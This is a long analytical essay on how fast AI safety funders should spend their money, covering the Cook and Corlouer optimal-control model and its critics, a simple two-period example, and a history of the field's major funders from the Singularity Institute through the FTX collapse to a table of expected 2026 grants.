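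That ceiling depends heavily on the value of leftover money. An earlier draft gave it no value, so the funder had no reason to save money for after AGI. The best plan in that draft was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, and sometimes all of it at once. Whether money stays useful after AGI, as MacAskill and Davidson claim, is therefore one of the most important questions for the spending rate.

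Dickens also tried replacing money with labour, which could go to either research or expanding the field. When expansion increased the field's capacity by 20% a year and the median AGI date was 2050, the best plan was to spend all labour on expansion until 2050. This result resembles the case for early field-building, but the plan would leave the world with almost no new research if AGI came early.

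### The Cook and Corlouer model

Cook and Corlouer's funder also controls all the AI safety money in the effective altruism community. The aim is to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, and money left over afterwards has no value. The funder holds three stocks, which change continuously:

- Money (M) grows with investment and the arrival of new donors, and shrinks as the funder spends it.
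- Research (R) includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models.
- Influence (I) is the community's ability to steer AI development, whether through personal connections or laws.

If the funder spends x a year on research and y a year on influence, the stocks change at these rates:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^a × R^b − kR

I′ = y^g × I^h × c − mI

The exponents *a* and *g* set how quickly returns diminish. Cook chose 0.3 for research, so doubling the yearly research budget produces 1.23 times as much new research. The exponent for influence is 0.2, so doubling its budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence.

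The exponents *b* and *h* determine whether an existing stock makes further progress easier. Cook set *b* to zero for lack of evidence either way, and *h* to 0.3 because a good reputation makes it easier to gain more influence. Both stocks also decay. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated, while influence loses 25%, which halves it in less than three years. Competition makes influence more expensive over time through *c*, which starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 in 2022 and can eventually fall to 0.02.

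Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At very low values the scarcer one limits preparedness, so even excellent research is useless if no developer adopts it. Cook chose ρ = 0.3, between these extremes.

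The probability that AGI goes well then follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Extra preparedness helps little at the bottom of the curve, most in the middle, and little again at the top. The constant *l* sets the steepness, and S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success. (The published appendix misprints two of these equations: influence decays with the wrong sign, and Q lacks its reciprocal.)

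Finally, the funder maximises U, the chance of success averaged over all possible AGI dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. Users enter two points, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the program fits a log-normal curve through them. The discount rate *d* accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At Cook's rate of 2% a year, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022.

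The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how much time remains before AGI. The funder then spends some fraction of the remaining money at a constant rate, and the extra research and influence count towards preparedness. Cook guessed that the alarm would come half a year before AGI and that the funder could spend only 10% of the remaining money in that time, because the funder might doubt the alarm, some assets are hard to sell, and transactions take time. The main results do not include a fire alarm.

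### How optimal control finds the best plan

A fund has to work out its best spending rate for 2026 together with its rates for later years, because money spent in 2026 won't be available in 2030, but the research it pays for will still help then. Optimal control is a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole series of decisions together when each one affects later ones.

The method assigns each stock a shadow price at every moment: how much one more unit of it would add to the final result. For money this is v_M and for research v_R. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research must be worth exactly as much as a dollar saved:

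v_M = v_R × a × x^(a − 1) × R^b

The right side is the research that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the value of that research. If it is larger than v_M, the funder should spend more on research now, and if it is smaller, the funder should save more. A similar equation holds for influence. At the end of the period, the money must have run out, and extra research or influence must be worth nothing because it has no future left to affect. A computer searches for a path that satisfies all these conditions. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the search sometimes finds a good plan but not the best one.

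### The recommended rates

The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the money set aside for AI safety. The figure in brackets is the gain in U compared with spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever. "Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. The harder cases also have flatter S-curves.

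| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6–8% (5.85%) | 5–9% (1.55%) |

The last row gives ranges because the original text is inconsistent. For the hard case, one passage gives 8% for 2040 and about 5% for 2050, another gives 6.5% for 2050, and a third gives 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050. The last two figures may be swapped, since spending falls as the AGI date moves later in every other comparison.

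The text also overstates some of the gains. It puts the best plan for medium difficulty and 2040 at around 30% better than constant spending, but the table of results gives 14.9%. The summary puts the gains over the community's likely spending at 15% to 50% in most cases, but six of the nine results are below 15% and none reaches 40%.

These gains are relative. In one run with the default budget, U was 0.317. If a good plan had raised U by 14.9% to reach that level, the improvement would be about four percentage points. This is a large benefit if the alternative is extinction, but a fund could easily lose as much by choosing poor projects. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain is so small that the fund should worry about project quality instead of its spending rate.

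Cook later ran a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. The simulation included the fire alarm, and these rates would be higher without it. Cook warned that the simulation used few samples, but it is a better guide for someone who doesn't trust any single set of inputs. It supports much less early spending than the headline figure of 35% does.

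### Why richer funds should spend faster

In the model, a larger fund should spend a higher percentage of its capital because the chance of success, Q, follows an S-curve as preparedness grows. The curve's slope at any point is l × Q × (1 − Q), so a unit of preparedness adds 6.5 times as much to the chance of success at Q = 50% as at Q = 4%. A large fund can reach the steep part quickly, but a small one gains little from small steps along the bottom, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

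The same curve explains much of the hard case. With a 2050 median, the fund has time to let its money grow before it starts climbing the curve. It probably doesn't have that time with a 2030 median, so the best plan is to spend quickly, though the gain is modest because the curve is so flat.

Additional money still has diminishing returns overall. Starting with ten times the default budget of $4 billion about doubled U, from 0.317 to 0.668. Above half the default budget, each doubling added roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, close to the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed. Below that level, a doubling added much less.

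### Saving for late scenarios

Cook and Corlouer found that saving for scenarios in which AGI comes later is seldom the best plan, even for a fund that expects AGI in 2030 and thinks little can go right by then. They give one example where it is the best plan, which assumes a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrives at once, a discount rate of only 0.5%, and research that can largely replace influence. The low chance of success makes early spending nearly useless, and the low discount rate makes late success almost as valuable as early success. Being able to replace influence with research protects the fund from having to buy influence after competition has made it expensive.

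In most other cases, early research also helps in late scenarios. At 3% decay a year, 43% of the research from 2022 is still useful in 2050. Diminishing returns also make it inefficient to save up for one large burst of spending. With an exponent of 0.3, spending ten years' research budget in a single year produces only twice as much research as one ordinary year, whereas spreading it over ten years produces ten times as much before decay. Even if investment doubles the saved money, the burst produces only 2.5 times as much research as an ordinary year.

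This is also where the model conflicts most with MacAskill and Davidson, who expect AI workers to let organisations grow rapidly during an intelligence explosion. If they are right, the penalty for a late burst of spending would be much smaller. Cook and Corlouer kept diminishing returns fixed, but thought they could plausibly become less severe as grantmakers built capacity. That would favour later spending, although a fund may first have to pay for the capacity.

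The opposite bet is to spend fast in case AGI comes early, even though the fund expects it late. This makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence quickly decays or becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer found such a case with a median AGI date of 2050 and medium difficulty. They recommended more study of this bet because, unlike saving, it is available only now.

A fire alarm raised U by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over a year. It also raised the best spending rate before the alarm, even though one might expect the chance of a final effort to encourage saving. The S-curve is again the likely explanation, since the prospect of extra preparedness at the end acts like a larger budget.

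### Limits and objections

The model needs about 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". Some inputs were out of date within weeks. The $4 billion budget came from an estimate that the whole effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, including the $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

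The timelines also need updating. When Cook and Corlouer published, a 2030 median was about eight years away. At the end of 2026, that corresponds to a median around 2034, and the 2040 and 2050 columns correspond to 2044 and 2054. Ord's median of 2038 therefore falls between the first two columns, which suggests a rate between 12% and 30% for medium difficulty. The Metaculus median of November 2030 is half as far away as the shortest case in the table. The log-normal curve also assigns almost no probability to AGI arriving in the first year or two, so it fits the forecasts for 2027 badly. Putting more weight on those years would raise the initial spending rate.

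Cook and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, to be that it leaves out research by others, such as universities or AI companies. The omission is harmless if there is little outside research, but if there is a great deal, the fund's own schedule hardly matters. Users can raise the discount rate to represent the chance that others solve the problem, but that treats a gradual process as a sudden, unexpected event. The model also omits the possibility that policy spending could delay AGI and that AI assistants could make safety research cheaper.

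Soon after the model was published, Trammell questioned its assumption of a single funder. One funder can look for the best schedule, but several funders respond to each other, so the problem becomes a game that quickly gets too complicated to solve. Cook replied that people in AI safety share a goal closely enough for one funder to be a reasonable approximation. That approximation is a rough fit in 2026, when Manifund expected Coefficient Giving to provide about $1 billion of some $1.8 billion in grants, with some double counting.

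Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One is that the value of spending after a fire alarm depends on the unit of money. The model gives last-minute research an exponent of 0.05, which should make it less productive than ordinary research, whose exponent is 0.3. If the funder spends $100 million and counts in millions, 100^0.05 is 1.3 and 100^0.3 is 4.0, as intended. But if the funder counts in billions, 0.1^0.05 is 0.9 and 0.1^0.3 is 0.5, so last-minute research becomes more productive. Cook accepted the criticism and noted that it doesn't affect the main results, which have no alarm and use millions, but it is still a reason to distrust precise estimates of the gains from an alarm.

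Other readers doubted that spending more could be so easy. One said that a much lower standard for grants seemed like a terrible idea, and suspected that the extra spending would do harm by giving the community a reputation for waste. The model assumes that funders never run out of projects, and that the projects gradually get worse but never become harmful. If funders have already paid for everything worth doing, a higher spending rate achieves nothing until someone starts new projects.

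Money can also go unspent because nobody has time to assess grants. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A fund short of grantmakers may know its ideal spending rate but be unable to reach it.

### A two-period example

In a much simpler model, a fund divides $100 million between two periods, 2027–2030 and 2031–2034. The research it produces in each period equals the square root of its spending in millions, and the chance of success rises in proportion to total research. AGI arrives between the periods with probability *q*, making the saved money useless. Otherwise, the savings grow by a factor of *G*.

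Let *q* be 20% and G be 1.5. Spending everything at once produces √100 = 10 units of research. Saving everything leaves $150 million, which produces √150 = 12.2 units, but only with 80% probability, so the expected amount is 9.8. If the fund spends half now, it gets √50 = 7.1 units. The other $50 million grows to $75 million and produces 8.7 units with 80% probability, for an expected 6.9. The expected total is 14.0, about 40% more than from spending or saving everything.

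The best share to spend in the first period is the one that makes the last dollar equally useful in both:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − q)² × G)

For this example the answer is 51%, or about 16% of the remaining money a year if the fund ignores growth during the period. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Chance that saved money becomes useless | G = 1.5 | G = 4 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
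| 0% | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| 20% | 51% | 28% | 14% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 29% |

MacAskill's tentative figure of spending 5% before the end of 2029 would follow if money stays useful after AGI and investments return about 20 times. The share rises considerably if you doubt either assumption. Stronger diminishing returns also raise it when investment returns are high. Replacing the square root with Cook's exponent of 0.3 raises the 29% in the bottom right corner to 50%.

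New donors can matter even more. If others will bring $100 million to the same work in the second period, the best share to spend now in the original example rises from 51% to 85%. If they will bring $144 million or more, the fund should spend everything now. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a flow of new donors to their own model and doubted that it would change the advice much, but they called those experiments preliminary.

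### What the largest funder spends in 2026

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most about 3% of the relevant capital on AI safety. For Open Philanthropy, they assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion would go to AI. They divided its $80 million of AI grants in 2021 by that sixth and got 2.6%.

The same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth at $20 billion in November 2025. The yearly commitment is about 5% of that, but the model's rates apply only to money set aside for AI safety, and the couple have not published what share of their wealth that is. The spending rate is 30% if the share is still a sixth, and 10% if it is half.

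Half is the more plausible guess. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving has also committed $1 billion to global health charities this year through the charity evaluator GiveWell, and describes that sum as a one-off surge. Some of the AI money comes from other donors. They gave over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If they also supply a fifth of the AI grants, the couple's own rate is about 8%.

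A spending rate of 8–10% matches Cook's simulation, which gave 8% a year until 2030. It is also close to the table's figure for medium difficulty and AGI about 28 years away, but only about a third of the rate for a median AGI date eight years away. Someone with short timelines who accepts the model should conclude that the largest funder is still spending too slowly, even after a roughly threefold increase in one year.

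The rate could be lower still, because public estimates of the couple's wealth may leave out their shares in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, a weak and largely machine-written source, guesses that Moskovitz owns 0.8–2.5% of the company, which would be worth $12 billion to $37.5 billion at Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion. If the $20 billion includes none of this stake and half of the combined total is for AI safety, $1 billion is 3.5–6% of the relevant capital. Some of that wealth may not be available to spend. Fortune reports that the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, a small fraction of the guessed total.

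Coefficient Giving's reasons for speeding up only partly match the model. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported that the available assets of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, and that the foundation wanted to give faster. By September 2026 the expected arrival of other donors had become a major reason. The organisation's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that funders with cash available should spend earlier, to balance those who will have more to give later. That argument concerns global health, but the two-period example gives the same result for AI safety. The piece also acknowledges that future funding depends on volatile share prices, how much of the money goes to charity soon, and how much of that reaches the cause.

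The model's rates are for the whole community's money, not for one donor's $200,000. If the community spends 10% a year and the donor thinks it should spend 20%, giving all $200,000 now moves the community's rate closer to 20% without exceeding it. By the same reasoning, a donor who thinks the right rate is 3% has reason to save everything. Trammell's patient and impatient donors also end up at these extremes, so two well-informed small donors may sensibly do opposite things with the same amount.

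## How the institutional funders of AI safety grew

In 2014, people working explicitly on AI safety spent $1.75 million, nearly all of it at two institutes, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). For 2026, the field's thirteen main funders expect to give about $1.85 billion. The first figure counts budgets and the second counts grants, but if they are roughly comparable, funding grew about a thousandfold in twelve years, or 79% a year. The growth was uneven. A handful of rich people supplied most of the money, and one of the largest sources disappeared within days in November 2022.

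### Individual donors, 2000 to 2014

The older of the two institutes opened in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote much of the early work on the dangers of AI. The institute's first large donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the start of his support to the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000.

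In *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor went through the institute's tax filings expecting many small donations, but found that a few people paid for most of the work. In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The budget was so small that a theft in 2009, which cost the institute $118,803, took nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

In February 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011). They also described how they had won over Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who got rich as one of the developers of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and donated after finding nobody. That winter he and another supporter,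 Edwin Evans, matched donations up to $125,000. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn 2020) described Tallinn as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat.

Karnofsky was not persuaded in 2011. He agreed that AI could be an existential risk, but the people he thought best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored or disagreed with them. He also saw few impressive achievements from the institute, and wanted to see some before recommending it.

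The other institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, was founded with money from James Martin, a rich writer on technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom learnt that Martin planned to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for FHI, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Besides Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers in its early years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that they sometimes had to research less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

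MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a team to build safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. FHI could have used a few hundred thousand dollars immediately, by letting its researchers drop the work they did for other grants. A donor with a billion dollars would have struggled to spend even 1% of it on AI safety in 2011, though $200,000 could have made a noticeable difference at FHI.

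### Elon Musk and the 2015 grants programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn co-founded in 2014, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The founders of Google's DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), this widespread agreement moved Elon Musk to give FLI $10 million for research.

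FLI offered $6 million of the money in a first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, followed the selection closely and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. It added $1,186,000, and FLI announced about $7 million for 37 teams that July.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why a fairly small addition to Musk's funding was useful. Musk's terms allowed FLI to pay out only $2 million a year for three years, so it could not spend the whole budget if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the extra projects would have been funded in this round without its grant, but fairly likely that some would have found money elsewhere. It also wanted talented applicants to leave with a good impression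 of the new field.

FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the round funded little work on deep learning, a weakness that looks larger today because all leading AI systems use that method.

The teams also took time to spend their grants. AI Impacts assumed that they spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It estimated the whole field's spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. These figures include rough guesses for safety researchers at companies, at $300,000 per researcher.

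### Open Philanthropy enters the field

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started in 2011. Moskovitz's money came from Facebook, which he co-founded. The couple relied on advisers to choose causes, so Karnofsky's opinion of AI risk influenced far more money than he had himself.

He changed his mind between 2011 and 2016. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 news report, gives FLI part of the credit. That fits his earlier objection, since the open letter showed that prominent AI researchers now took the subject seriously. He also had technical advisers he trusted, including Dario Amodei, who helped review the 2015 applications and later co-founded Anthropic.

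Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority that year. He judged the cause by three criteria:

- Importance was extremely high. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and thought it might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution.
- Neglectedness was high, because few other funders or researchers were working on the worst risks.
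- Tractability, the prospect of making progress, was only reasonable.

He also argued that the sooner his staff understood the field, the sooner they could give well. This argument supports starting early in order to learn, which does not require spending much at once. He called the cause a larger bet than any other that year, though not necessarily in dollars.

The first large grants followed quickly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. In 2017 it promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a lifetime total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly ten times what the Thiel Foundation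 gave.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants reached about $80 million in 2021. Its commitments for technical AI safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving attributes the latest acceleration partly to visible AI progress, including AI agents that write software and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies. It has also sped up its decisions. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval.

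### Cryptocurrency and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In 2017 a rise in cryptocurrency prices created another group of donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records several gifts to MIRI from people who had got rich this way. The largest of these donors, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given MIRI $5.4 million over the years. Tallinn began to give through organisations as well as directly. He funded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grants, and in 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began to organise his giving.

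SFF has several part-time recommenders evaluate applicants. Each recommender estimates how much good every applicant could do with each additional sum of money, which gives a marginal value curve for each organisation. Software uses these curves to simulate how each recommender would divide the budget. Tallinn can see where the recommenders disagree and decides how much weight to give each of them.

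SFF's yearly totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, rising to $64 million in 2026. Manifund reports a total of about $216 million since SFF began, which leaves about $43 million for the first four years. The 2026 increase came mostly from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and provided $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. SFF had expected to recommend $14–28 million in that round. The round's chief organiser acknowledged that the process caused confusion, delayed decisions and angered some evaluators.

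### The $46 billion estimate

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism as a whole, and that this total had grown 37% a year since 2015. About half of the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna, and roughly a third to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, mainly Sam Bankman-Fried.

In the estimate, "committed" meant that the owners intended to give the money away at some point, mostly to causes other than AI safety. They had not put it in charitable accounts, and much of its value depended on the prices of Facebook shares and cryptocurrency.

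Both fell in 2022. The estimate that Cook and Corlouer used that October comes to $15.3 billion without Bankman-Fried's share. On these figures, the total fell by two thirds from its 2021 level within 16 months, though the methods behind the two estimates may have differed.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried had planned to give away his earnings since he was a student, when MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by earning money to donate than by working for a charity. His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund on 28 February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, a former programme officer at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. It funded work in about ten areas, including AI, pandemics and effective altruism itself, so only part of its total spending went to AI safety.

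At its launch, the Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021, six years after its first, still totaled less than $100 million. The Future Fund had a very small staff, so it tried to save their time by delegating decisions to other people.

Its June 2022 update reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which it had found in three ways:

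- Regrantors, people who gave away part of the fund's money on their own judgement, made 168 grants worth $31 million, or about $185,000 each.
- An open call drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69, about 4%, for $26 million in all.
- The staff found 25 grants themselves, worth $73 million, or almost $3 million each.

By September the fund had committed about $160 million. Its largest grants included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and almost $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. That month it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's minds about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

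FTX failed before the Future Fund could meet many of its funding commitments. Customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November, and FTX couldn't pay them because it had secretly lent their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

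Grantees who had not yet received their money lost it. Some had already hired staff, left jobs or turned down other offers. Grantees who had been paid could face a clawback, because US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover certain payments from the two years before the bankruptcy if the company got no fair value in return. A charitable grant usually brings the giver nothing of financial value, and the fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it had paid fell within the two years.

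Some grantees therefore left the money untouched, and others gave it back. The Alignment Research Center, a technical research group, announced that it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. Months of legal uncertainty burdened many small grantees, even if nobody asked them for the money.

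Open Philanthropy could not fill the whole gap. It invited applications from affected grantees, but paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and community growth while it decided how much to raise its standards. Its main source of money had also shrunk, as shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. The two largest fortunes behind the field both depended on the technology boom, although they had looked like separate sources of money. In October 2023, Skoglund and Jona noted in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* that the number of funding sources had grown.

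The episode is evidence against counting on money that a donor has only promised. It is weaker evidence on whether the fund was wrong to spend fast. FTX would have collapsed whatever the grantmakers did, and any money they had saved would have gone to its creditors. But clawbacks reached money already paid, so fast spending did not fully protect the projects.

### The main funders in late 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026 gives the most complete list of current funders. The table shows its estimates in millions of dollars, with a dash where it gives no figure.

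| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Rich donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
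| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | The German investor Jan Beckers |
| BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 23 | Various donors |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest newcomer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its work on AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's money comes from OpenAI, whose products many AI safety groups criticise.

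Other funders have tried to avoid that kind of conflict. Astralis, which funds safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect the value of its own investments.

Staff numbers vary much more between funders than budgets do. Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 people on AI, or one for every $13 million it expects to give. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people on its AI resilience team, or one for every $83 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, has about one staff member. This matches the complaint in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked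 on grantmakers* that too few people are available to assess projects.

### Why the threefold rise is only approximate

The total for 2026 is 3.3 times the total for 2025, but the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, a training organisation that now makes grants, and BlueDot's own grants are also in the table. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture much, which is plausible because the smallest funders together give so little.

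The expected sums are a larger problem. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. Astralis had raised only about $60 million of its $100 million by August. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million, Longview directs only $75 million, as it did across all causes in 2025, and Astralis stops at $60 million, the 2026 total drops to $1.57 billion, which is still 2.8 times the 2025 total.

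The 2025 column is also incomplete. Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025, and Beckers's foundation has supported AI safety groups since 2023. For funders with sums above zero in both years, leaving out BlueDot's negligible 2025 grants, the total rises from $566 million to $1,436 million, a factor of 2.5.

Some of the money goes to other risks or causes. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its work, including animal welfare. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI alone. It counts biosecurity grants separately, and those exceeded $150 million by September. By its own narrower definition, its AI commitments grew at least 2.8-fold, from $351 million to over $1 billion. Outsiders can't yet check this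 because its public database for 2026 showed only $287 million by November and lacked some of the largest grants.

The table also records grants in the year they are committed, even if they are spent later. The $160 million for the alignment organisation Resolution counts fully towards 2026, though Resolution will spend it over several years. If the 2026 grants take as long to reach researchers as FLI's did, much of the money will pay for work in 2027 and 2028. A donor judging how crowded the field is this year should therefore assume that spending has risen by less than the table suggests. For the next two years, the donor should assume that spending is higher than new commitments suggest, because organisations will still be spending the 2026 grants while new ones arrive.

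After these corrections, commitments grew by a factor of roughly two and a half to three. The table also omits AI companies' own safety teams, most government programmes and many smaller donors. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### Dependence on one fortune

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The share from its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, differs because other donors provide some of Coefficient Giving's money and Moskovitz also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons. If other donors provide a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, as they did across all its causes in 2025, the couple's share of the field's funding fell from about 58% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. If all of Coefficient Giving's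 AI money is theirs, their share fell from 72% to 56%.

Much of this decline depends on planned giving. Funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give $852 million in 2026, of which $650 million would come from four funders (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis). On the more cautious figures above, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total would be 64%.

Individual organisations can depend on one funder even more than the field does. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a technical research group. But one Open Philanthropy grant from September 2025 was worth $28.7 million over three years, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. If the total is only slightly above $30 million, the other four supporters provided very little of it.

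If the couple halved their giving through Coefficient Giving, the field could lose up to $500 million a year, more than the OpenAI Foundation and Longview together expect to give. They might do so because share prices fell or because they changed their minds about a type of work. SFF was once the obvious alternative for a project that Open Philanthropy had rejected, but Moskovitz now provides 46% of the money for its main round. SFF's separate recommenders may still approve a project that Coefficient Giving's staff turned down, but they offer less protection if the couple's fortune shrinks.

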